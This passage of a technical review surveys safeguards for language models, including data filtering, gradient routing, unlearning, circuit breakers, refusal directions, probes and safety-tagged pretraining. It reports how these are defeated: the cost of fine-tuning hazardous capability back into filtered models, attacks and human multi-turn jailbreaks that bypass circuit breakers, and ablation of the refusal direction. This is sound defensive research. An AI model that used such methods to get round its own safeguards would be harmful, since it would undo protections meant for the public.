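A later post, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, calls filtering "a blunt instrument". With filtering, a developer who wants one model for vetted virologists and another for the public has to train both. Anthropic and its partner AE Studio tried adding a removable group of neurons for each sensitive subject. During training on virology text, the model can use everything it has already learned, but the text changes only the virology neurons. Deleting those neurons after training removed the capability about as well as filtering did, and the capability was about as hard to restore by fine-tuning.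 With four subjects that could each be kept or removed, one training run gave 16 possible models. The largest model tested had five billion parameters, the tests measured text prediction instead of practical tasks, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its production models.

### Whether filtering is redundant

The results with supplied text lead to the objection that filtering would add nothing if a developer's other safeguards worked. Even if the data were filtered perfectly, an agent with web search might find the missing papers and use them, so the developer would have to train it not to do so, or monitor what it reads and writes. If those safeguards worked, they would also stop a model that had learned the same facts in pretraining.

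For a hosted model, this argument depends on how reliable the other safeguards are. O'Brien and colleagues expect some attacks to get past input classifiers, and those attacks can extract less from a filtered model. The developer also controls the search tool, so it could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford instead propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. They found that most of filtering's benefit comes early in training, so a developer could add the sensitive material back later without starting again.

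The objection fails for an open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor its use after release. Filtering is useful there but not sufficient, since whoever runs the model can connect it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, people can look it up themselves and the model gives them little extra help. This is reasonable for a small model that answers single questions, but much less convincing for a capable agent, which could find the papers, explain them to a beginner and help when an experiment goes wrong.

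## How cheaply data filtering is undone in medical and protein models

O'Brien and colleagues measured tamper resistance mainly in fine-tuning steps, while three studies from 2026 measured it in tokens, computation or dollars. Instead of weapons knowledge, two of these studies used ordinary medicine and the third used viral proteins, both of which are easier to test in small models.

### Filtering single tokens

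The filters in *Deep Ignorance* drop whole documents. This discards harmless text when a long article contains one medical sentence, and a looser filter would let that sentence through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

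To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's representations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They took one built for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and had Claude pick out the medical features, about 600 in all. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active on it, or just one if it is next to a token already labelled medical. They repeated the second rule until the labels stopped changing, so that the labels would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

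Running the autoencoder over the whole training set would take too much compute, so its labels were used to train a probe that needs much less. The probe uses representations from two small language models, one of which processes the text backwards. The backward model helps because the words after "virus" may show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program.

They then tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. With loss masking, the model still sees medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

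They measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30 times. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two medical exams but did only slightly worse in biology.

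The slowdown describes how little the model learned. To measure how hard it is to restore the knowledge, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered one. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representations of a topic. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many. So switching from document filtering to token removal increased the slowdown more than 200-fold, but increased the number of tokens needed for recovery only about ninefold.

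The method also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this removes more harmless text and makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer still needs to control what a filtered model does when someone asks about the missing subject. A model without medical knowledge might be bad at recognising medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then trying them on new examples.

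The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary requests barely more often. Document filtering made refusal training less effective, and the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think refusal is easier after token removal because the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why earlier studies found that filtering toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, since toxic sentences mostly consist of words the model has seen elsewhere. The distinction is coarse, though. Probes on the filtered models could separate medical text from other text but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily allow one and block the other.

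### Training against medical text

Filtering normally leaves the removed documents unused. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of them as negative examples during pretraining. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-scoring ones, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one suppression step on documents from the top 5%:

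θ<sup>(*s*+1)</sup> = Update(θ<sup>(*s*)</sup>, ∇*L*<sub>F</sub>(θ<sup>(*s*)</sup>); *c*η<sub>*t*</sub>)

θ is the model's weights, and "Update" is one step of the optimiser. *L*<sub>F</sub> is the usual prediction loss on medical text with its sign reversed, so reducing it makes the model worse at predicting that text. The current learning rate is η<sub>*t*</sub>, and *c*, which was 3 or 5 in the main experiments, makes the suppression steps larger than ordinary ones. With the simplest optimiser, the rule would add *c*η<sub>*t*</sub> times the gradient of the ordinary loss instead of subtracting it. One extra step in 50 adds about 2% to training compute.

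The table shows results for models with about one billion parameters. The question losses are relative to an unfiltered model, and a higher loss means the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. Recovery means matching the unfiltered model's loss on unseen PubMed papers.

| Method | Medical question loss | Biology question loss | Fine-tuning tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
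| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering alone, and it harmed biology performance less than token filtering or RMU did. RMU raised loss on medical questions the most but added little resistance to fine-tuning, so the initial loss is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to undo an intervention.

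The timing of the suppression seems to matter. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to a finished model with 521 million parameters, the resources needed for recovery rose by at most 6%. Applying it during pretraining raised them 13.5-fold. DETER's advantage over document filtering was about threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. But Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

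### What recovery costs in dollars

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated how much it takes to restore capabilities removed by data filtering. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein sequence, and biologists can use it to predict how a mutation will affect the protein. Developers usually release the weights of these models, and some developers already leave viral data out of training. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins.

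The larger models lost more from filtering. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins with laboratory measurements. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the two sets of models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best.

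They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences. To convert computation into money, they assumed an H100, a common data-centre chip, running at 34% of its peak speed and rented for $4 an hour:

cost in dollars = 4 × operations / (0.34 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3,600)

The next table gives the cost of restoring the models' ability to fill in amino acids. These costs are for the strictest filter and, for models with up to 650 million parameters, a group of viruses that was relatively expensive to recover. The dollar range for the largest model comes from the study, and the other figures come from the same formula.

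| Parameters | Operations to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 × 10<sup>18</sup> | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10<sup>18</sup> | $47–79 |

Benign fine-tuning also restored some of the lost ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on mutation data from non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so the filtered one was still 0.091 behind.

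Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filtering of the 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had needed about 17 hours on two H200 chips for four fine-tuning runs, which averages 8.5 chip-hours per run:

2 × 17 / 4 = 8.5

Maiwald and colleagues allow 10 hours for a run that updates all the weights, at $5 an hour, which comes to $50. A separate calculation gives a similar answer. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning on 305 million tokens takes

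6 × (6.86 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.05 × 10<sup>8</sup>) ≈ 1.26 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

or about $42 at the H100 price.

This estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. That's reasonable for viral proteins, because most sequences are public, but O'Brien and colleagues expect good biothreat data to be harder to get than computing power. The attacker also needs to know how to fine-tune a language model.

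The $50 attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran did not fully undo the filter. Their filtered models still did worse on biothreat questions afterward.

### Large ratios and small bills

DETER's 20-fold improvement is compatible with a bill of less than $100 because the improvement is a ratio. It helps a developer choose between two methods, but whether the safeguard would stop anyone depends on the absolute cost. Fine-tuning a model with 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which costs about four cents at the H100 price above. Undoing document filtering alone costs about a fifth of a cent. Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small.

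The results also depend on what counts as recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common vocabulary, without learning many medical facts. Glarou and Jaggi checked for this by testing their models on medical questions as soon as the loss on PubMed text had recovered. These are the results at 521 million parameters, again relative to the unfiltered model.

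| Method | Medical question loss before fine-tuning | When text loss has recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The document-filtered model had fully recovered on PubMed text, but it was no better at medical questions than before. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from general damage caused by fine-tuning. DETER's loss on non-medical questions, for example, rose from +0.28 to +0.71 over the same period.

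DETER also looks less impressive when judged by medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the one-billion-parameter models to 16 million tokens. DETER still answered worse than the document-filtered model, but by then it was about level with token filtering, despite its ninefold advantage over token filtering in text loss.

This helps explain why the effect of filtering can seem to disappear after 0.1 million tokens in one study and persist after 305 million in another. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on questions. The protein results are harder to dismiss this way, because predicting the effects of mutations is a practical task, and that ability recovered too. At 3 billion parameters, restoring it took 4.8–7.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, fewer than restoring the ability to fill in amino acids.

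### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models recover with a smaller share of their pretraining compute, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models need a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover.

The disagreement comes partly from how the two teams trained their models. Rathi and Radford followed the usual practice of giving larger models more data, so pretraining compute grew roughly with the square of model size. The document-filtered models in DETER were trained the same way, and they show how this lowers recovery compute as a share of pretraining compute. Undoing the filter took 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion. Recovery compute rose about sevenfold between those sizes, because each token takes more compute in a larger model, but pretraining compute rose about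 83-fold. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so their share could fall only if recovery took fewer tokens.

But some of the disagreement is real, because larger protein models needed more tokens to recover than smaller ones, and larger medical models didn't. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. They found that larger models did learn faster during fine-tuning, but filtering had also left them with more to relearn.

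The evidence for this trend is weakest at the largest size. A 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as many operations per token as a 650-million-parameter one. Dividing the larger model's 14–24 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which overlaps with the smaller model's 4.1–4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The number of tokens therefore clearly rose up to 650 million parameters but may have levelled off after that. The total number of operations still rose, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

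### Confining a subject to removable parameters

The removable neurons in Anthropic's "off switch" rely on gradient routing, which depends less on complete labels than filtering does. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer, alongside the layer's large core module. The combined output is

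*h*<sub>out</sub> = Σ *m<sub>i</sub>* *E<sub>i</sub>*(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

where *E<sub>i</sub>* is a module and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it isn't. The core is always on. When a batch of virology text arrives, the virology module is on too, and training always updates it. In the main experiment, training updated the shared parameters on only half of these batches, so most of the specialised knowledge had to go into the module. On ordinary text, a random module was sometimes on as well, which taught the core to work with or without it.

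To test the method with incomplete labels, Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss on the removed subjects, so a lower score means better removal. Gradient routing scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. A filter lets unlabelled virology text into ordinary training. Gradient routing keeps all the modules on for unlabelled text, and Roland and colleagues think a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from that virology text.

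*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for another version of gradient routing, which removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When the labels contained errors, the method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge.

For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the module before publishing the weights. An attacker could still fine-tune the rest of the model to relearn the subject. Roland and colleagues tested this attack with only about 0.5 million tokens per subject and expect a larger one to restore some of the capability. They haven't tested how well the separation lasts when a developer trains the model to follow instructions.

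### Unlearning, then training a fresh copy

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data can instead combine unlearning with distillation, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities.

One experiment shows why unlearning alone is fragile. It used a small model trained on English and Korean, and a second trained only on English. The bilingual model was then trained to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept something that helped it relearn Korean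 but didn't show in its outputs, and the new model didn't acquire this by copying outputs.

In practice, the developer has no clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean and distilled the result into a fresh model. This also made relearning much slower. The developer can test the unlearned model before distilling it, but can see the effect of a data filter only after training.

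Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

θ<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − α)θ<sub>unlearned</sub> + αβ*N*

*N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. If both are 1, the model starts again from random weights. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

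The method's results were less convincing on a realistic model, Gemma 2 2B. It made the knowledge tested by the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity harder to restore, but it lowered the general-knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they didn't repair the model for long enough, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much data as Google had used for pretraining.

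### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of a much larger open-weight model in October 2026. The removal reportedly lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

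Moonshot probably removed the material from the post-training data. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the model as a successor to Kimi K3, post-trained from the same base with much more reinforcement learning. But Maier seems to infer the shared base from the models' similar size, and Moonshot's announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report, so the stage at which the material was removed isn't firmly established. If Maier is right, the filtering happened after pretraining, and the weights probably still contain whatever the base model had learned about cyberattacks.

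The removal also took away only a small part of the new model's improvement. The score still rose 48 points over Kimi K3, and would have risen 57.5 without the removal. Much of the remaining skill may come from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no training method can cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap this much.

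## Circuit breakers and a language model's internal representations

If a model's weights still contain dangerous knowledge, as Kimi's probably do, the developer can try to disrupt the internal states in which the model uses it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing this by fine-tuning. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, so an unusually worded request may get through. Circuit breaking instead targets the model's internal states once it starts producing a harmful answer, however the user worded the request.

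### How circuit breaking works

The developer needs a set of harmful texts and a set of benign ones. For the benign set, Zou and colleagues used ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. Llama 3 already refuses many requests, so they added examples of refusals to preserve this behaviour during training. They also needed Llama 3 to represent harmful content, which they achieved by deleting the requests from many harmful examples and leaving only the answers, so that the model had no request to refuse.

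The developer then freezes one copy of the model and trains a LoRA correction on another. Both copies process the same text, and the training compares their representations at chosen layers. If *r* is the frozen copy's representation of a harmful text and *r′* is the new one, the first loss is

*L*<sub>harmful</sub> = max(0, (*r* · *r′*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*r′*‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). For benign text, the second loss is the distance between the old and new representations:

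*L*<sub>benign</sub> = ‖*r* − *r′*‖

Over *T* training steps, the total loss at step *t* is

*L* = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) *L*<sub>harmful</sub> + α(*t*/2*T*) *L*<sub>benign</sub>

where α sets the overall scale. At first only the harmful text counts, and by the end the two losses have equal weight.

Real representations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the old representation of a harmful text is (3, 4). If the new one is (4, 3), the cosine and the loss are both 0.96. If training moves it to (4, −3), both fall to zero. A benign text whose representation has drifted from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4) adds a loss of 0.5, which training reduces by moving the representation back towards (2, 1).

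The later layers learned to work with the old representation but now receive an unrelated one, so the model tends to write gibberish instead of a harmful answer.

### Two related methods

RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, also moves unwanted representations and holds the others in place. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

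*L* = E‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*<sub>F</sub>) − *cu*‖² + α E‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*<sub>R</sub>) − *h*<sub>old</sub>(*x*<sub>R</sub>)‖²

E means an average over texts, *x*<sub>F</sub> is a text from the forget domain, *x*<sub>R</sub> is a text from the retain domain, and *h* is the representation at one layer. The vector *u* is a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout training, and the target is *c* times *u*. If *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, RMU pulls the representation of every forget-domain text towards (6, 8). Circuit breaking allows any representation at right angles to the old one, instead of setting a single target.

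If RMU works perfectly, the later layers receive almost the same vector for every virology question and can't distinguish the questions. Dang and colleagues argue that this makes the scores for the next token partly random, which would explain the model's wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, where representations can be longer than *c*. Their variant of RMU adjusts *c* to the length of each representation.

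*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called CUT, which replaces the random vector with the difference between the model's representations when it is told it is a novice and when it is told it is an expert. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods in this family for disturbing representations without distinguishing the features that carry the unwanted knowledge.

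Latent adversarial training takes a different approach, teaching the model to behave safely even when something disturbs its activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two parts. The first part, *f*, turns a prompt *x* into activations, and the second, *g*, turns activations into an answer. A simulated attacker looks for a disturbance δ, no larger than ε, that makes a particular harmful answer *y*<sub>bad</sub> as likely as possible:

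δ\* = argmin<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*<sub>bad</sub>)

The developer then adjusts the weights θ to make the safe answer *y*<sub>safe</sub> likely despite the disturbance:

min<sub>θ</sub> *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ\*), *y*<sub>safe</sub>)

An older, untargeted version chooses δ to make the safe answer unlikely, without aiming for any particular harmful one.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined the targeted version with a similar defence that disturbs the model's input vectors, and with refusal training. On Llama 3 8B, attacks that supply the beginning of the model's answer succeeded 48.8% of the time before this training and 6.8% afterwards. Refusal training alone reduced the rate to 13.5%. The combined method lowered the general-knowledge score from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it almost unchanged.

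### The results of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breaking on harmful requests, both without an attack and with nine kinds of attack. The requests' average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed, but the false refusal rate on real users' requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

Circuit breakers were also applied to LLaVA-NeXT, a model that accepts images and text. When testers with access to the weights optimised images to trigger harmful answers, the model complied 84% less often than before, and its scores on two image benchmarks stayed within 0.5% of the original.

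To test agents, the team wrote 100 requests for harmful actions that used tools, such as sending messages or opening web pages. Circuit breaking reduced compliance by more than 80%, even when the tester forced the model to begin its response with a tool call. The model kept its score on a benchmark of ordinary tool use.

However, the harms this method protects against depend on the harmful examples used in training. Training on only one category of harm, such as cybercrime, protected best against that category, and the protection carried over better to similar categories than to distant ones.

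### What stronger tests found

One attack in the original evaluation altered the vectors that represent the input, which requires the attacker to run the model themselves. It succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% with an improved attack of the same kind. The improved attack also worked on other models, so the result is stronger evidence that the original test was too weak than that circuit breaking is especially vulnerable.

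Circuit breaking also failed against people who could only chat with the model. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes each per request and unlimited messages. The testers got harmful answers to 51.7% of 240 requests from the circuit-broken Llama 3, while six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. The testers' success rate was 75.4% against latent adversarial training and 70.4% against Cygnet, a closed model that combines circuit breaking with other controls. Cygnet's developers had reported a 0% success rate for every text-only attack.

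Zou and colleagues claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, so the human test went beyond their claim. The test didn't include an ordinary Llama 3 for comparison, so it's unclear how much circuit breaking slowed the testers down. Some testers also disliked using the model, reporting that one burst of gibberish ruined the rest of the conversation.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, including circuit breaking, using a large computing budget and attacks adapted to each defence. An automated search over prompts succeeded against circuit breaking 100% of the time, which removed much of the remaining doubt about whether it can be bypassed. They didn't try to measure how much computation an attacker needs, so a defence that fails this test may still stop casual misuse.

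Their explanation fits circuit breaking less well than their result does, because they group it with defences that train on a fixed collection of attacks and then fail on new ones. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers to avoid having to collect attacks. Perhaps the new prompts led to harmful answers whose representations differed from those in the training set, but neither study tests this.

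### Refusal as a direction

People who have the weights can also suppress refusal without retraining the model on harmful examples. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each one, a single direction in the representations that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests while keeping most of their other abilities. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous.

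This suggests that ordinary refusal training adds little more than a fairly simple switch. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted such a direction from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked it with the same two interventions.

Refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons and those made because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. But steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, reducing harmful answers while increasing needless refusals. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that all the refusals share a core set of features, with other features shaping the style of each kind.

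*Minionese* (2026) summarises work from 2025 that also separates refusal from the recognition of harm. A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing while the model's representations still mark the request as harmful. A probe could then detect a harmful request that the model fails to refuse.

Circuit breaking doesn't depend on the directions in a model's activations that control refusal. When Zou and colleagues tampered with those directions, the attack success rate was 91.2% on ordinary Llama 3 and 8.7% on the circuit-broken version. Someone with the weights can still undo circuit breaking by fine-tuning the model.

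### Why the protection fades under fine-tuning

Sheshadri and colleagues draw on earlier research that compared fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around capabilities that stay much the same. On this account, safety training adds a thin wrapper that blocks or redirects a capability, and a little more training is enough to remove the wrapper.

Li, Pan and colleagues found that for CUT, an RMU-style method, they could calculate the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it. The rest of the network keeps its original weights.

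Early tests seemed to contradict the thin-layer account, but they did not rule it out, because knowledge can be missing from a model's activations while the weights that would produce it remain largely intact. Probes trained on CUT models' activations answered the hazardous questions only slightly better than chance, and an automated prompt attack produced only gibberish after more than seven hours. Li, Pan and colleagues concluded that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge.

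Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this more directly. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then attacked each resulting model through its inputs and by tampering with its activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for some of these methods. The last column is a score for ordinary conversation.

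| Method | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR, which trains against simulated tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking gave the best balance of forgetting and general ability before the attacks, and it held up well against changed inputs. Tampering then restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step restored over 25 percentage points of accuracy for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted tampering much better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model could hardly hold a conversation.

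Sheshadri and colleagues reported that latent adversarial training made unlearned knowledge harder to relearn, but Che and colleagues found no such benefit when they added it to RMU.

Such fast recovery would be hard to explain if circuit breaking had erased the knowledge, though some of the attacks trained the model on biology papers, which could have taught it a few of the answers. Benign fine-tuning gives cleaner evidence. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not help the filtered models answer the same questions. The articles therefore can't have supplied the missing facts, so the circuit-broken models must have kept them.

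The thin-layer account would also explain why Lee and colleagues' unlearned model relearned its lost subject faster than a fresh copy learned it, and why Glarou and Jaggi's suppression steps hardly slowed recovery when applied to a finished model.

Rosati and colleagues' 2026 retest complicates this account, because if models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds, the speed of recovery is an unreliable measure of how much knowledge a model has kept. This objection applies less to the Wikipedia result, since even a model that learns quickly can't learn facts from text that doesn't contain them. The thin-layer explanation therefore holds up well for RMU and circuit breaking. It does not extend to every safeguard that developers add after pretraining, because Lee and colleagues' distillation is also added then and lasts longer.

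### Changing representations or reading them

Zou and colleagues also tested probes that read the representations without changing them. They trained the probes on the same harmful and benign texts, and replaced an answer with a refusal if a probe flagged any token in it as harmful. They set the threshold so that the probes wrongly refused about as many ordinary requests as the circuit-broken models did. The table gives the average attack success rate over plain requests and four kinds of attack.

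| Safeguard | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Probe with a small neural network | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breaking | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The better probe came fairly close to matching circuit breaking, and on Mistral it did slightly better against two of the attacks. But the attackers didn't know about the probes or try to fool them, so these figures probably overstate how well the probes work.

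Barez and colleagues trace probes back to studies of whether a network's activations carry information such as sentence length, and they urge caution about what finding such information proves. Researchers who want to explain how a model works must show that it uses the information, but an operator who just wants to stop harmful answers needs only a reliable correlation that attackers can't break.

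A circuit-broken model takes no extra computation to run, but the operator has to train it again to change how strict the safeguard is.

A probe needs an operator who has access to the activations, chooses a threshold and decides what happens when the probe's score crosses it. The operator can change the threshold immediately or replace the probe after a new attack appears.

Zou and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches by using a probe to detect when a circuit breaker has triggered, since triggering sharply alters the model's representations. The system could then stop generating gibberish and tell the user that it had classified the request as harmful.

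## Tagging unsafe text in training and avoiding it at decoding

A developer can build a warning signal into pretraining, rather than adding a probe to a finished model, by teaching the model to predict a special token that marks unsafe text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* with SafeLM, a family of language models with 1.7 billion parameters. The signal is useful only if the decoding method uses it, so this safeguard acts during both pretraining and decoding.

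### Four changes to the training data

Maini and colleagues started by filtering. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 with both a small classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, and used the higher score.

Next, they had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite documents with scores of 1 to 3 to keep the facts and add context. For example, a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child and talks about racism.

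They turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. They also rewrote these conversations as educational articles, which they call moral education.

Finally, they added the tag. In unsafe passages, they inserted the special token at random, at about 5% of positions. Safe text never contained it. This gives the tag's probability a simple meaning. If *q* is the probability that the current passage is a flagged one, a perfect predictor would give

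P(tag comes next) = 0.05 × *q*

A 4% prediction would mean the passage is 80% likely to be flagged. But a flagged passage has only an 8% chance of running for 50 tokens without a tag (0.95<sup>50</sup>), so a perfect predictor would also lower *q* as untagged text accumulated. A fixed alarm threshold would therefore work badly in long answers.

### How SafeBeam uses the tag

SafeBeam, the decoding method, modifies beam search, which keeps several partial answers, extends each with several possible next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Before choosing which results to keep, SafeBeam computes the probability that each candidate's next token would be the unsafe-text tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

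Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house, and the answer so far is "To get in, you". For simplicity, the system in this example keeps only one partial answer.

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability of the tag after it |
|---|---|---|
| could | 40% | 4.0% |
| break | 30% | 4.5% |
| should | 20% | 1.5% |
| need | 10% | 1.0% |

Ordinary beam search would choose "could". SafeBeam discards "could" and "break". It then chooses "should" over "need" because "should" is more probable, even though "need" has the lowest tag probability.

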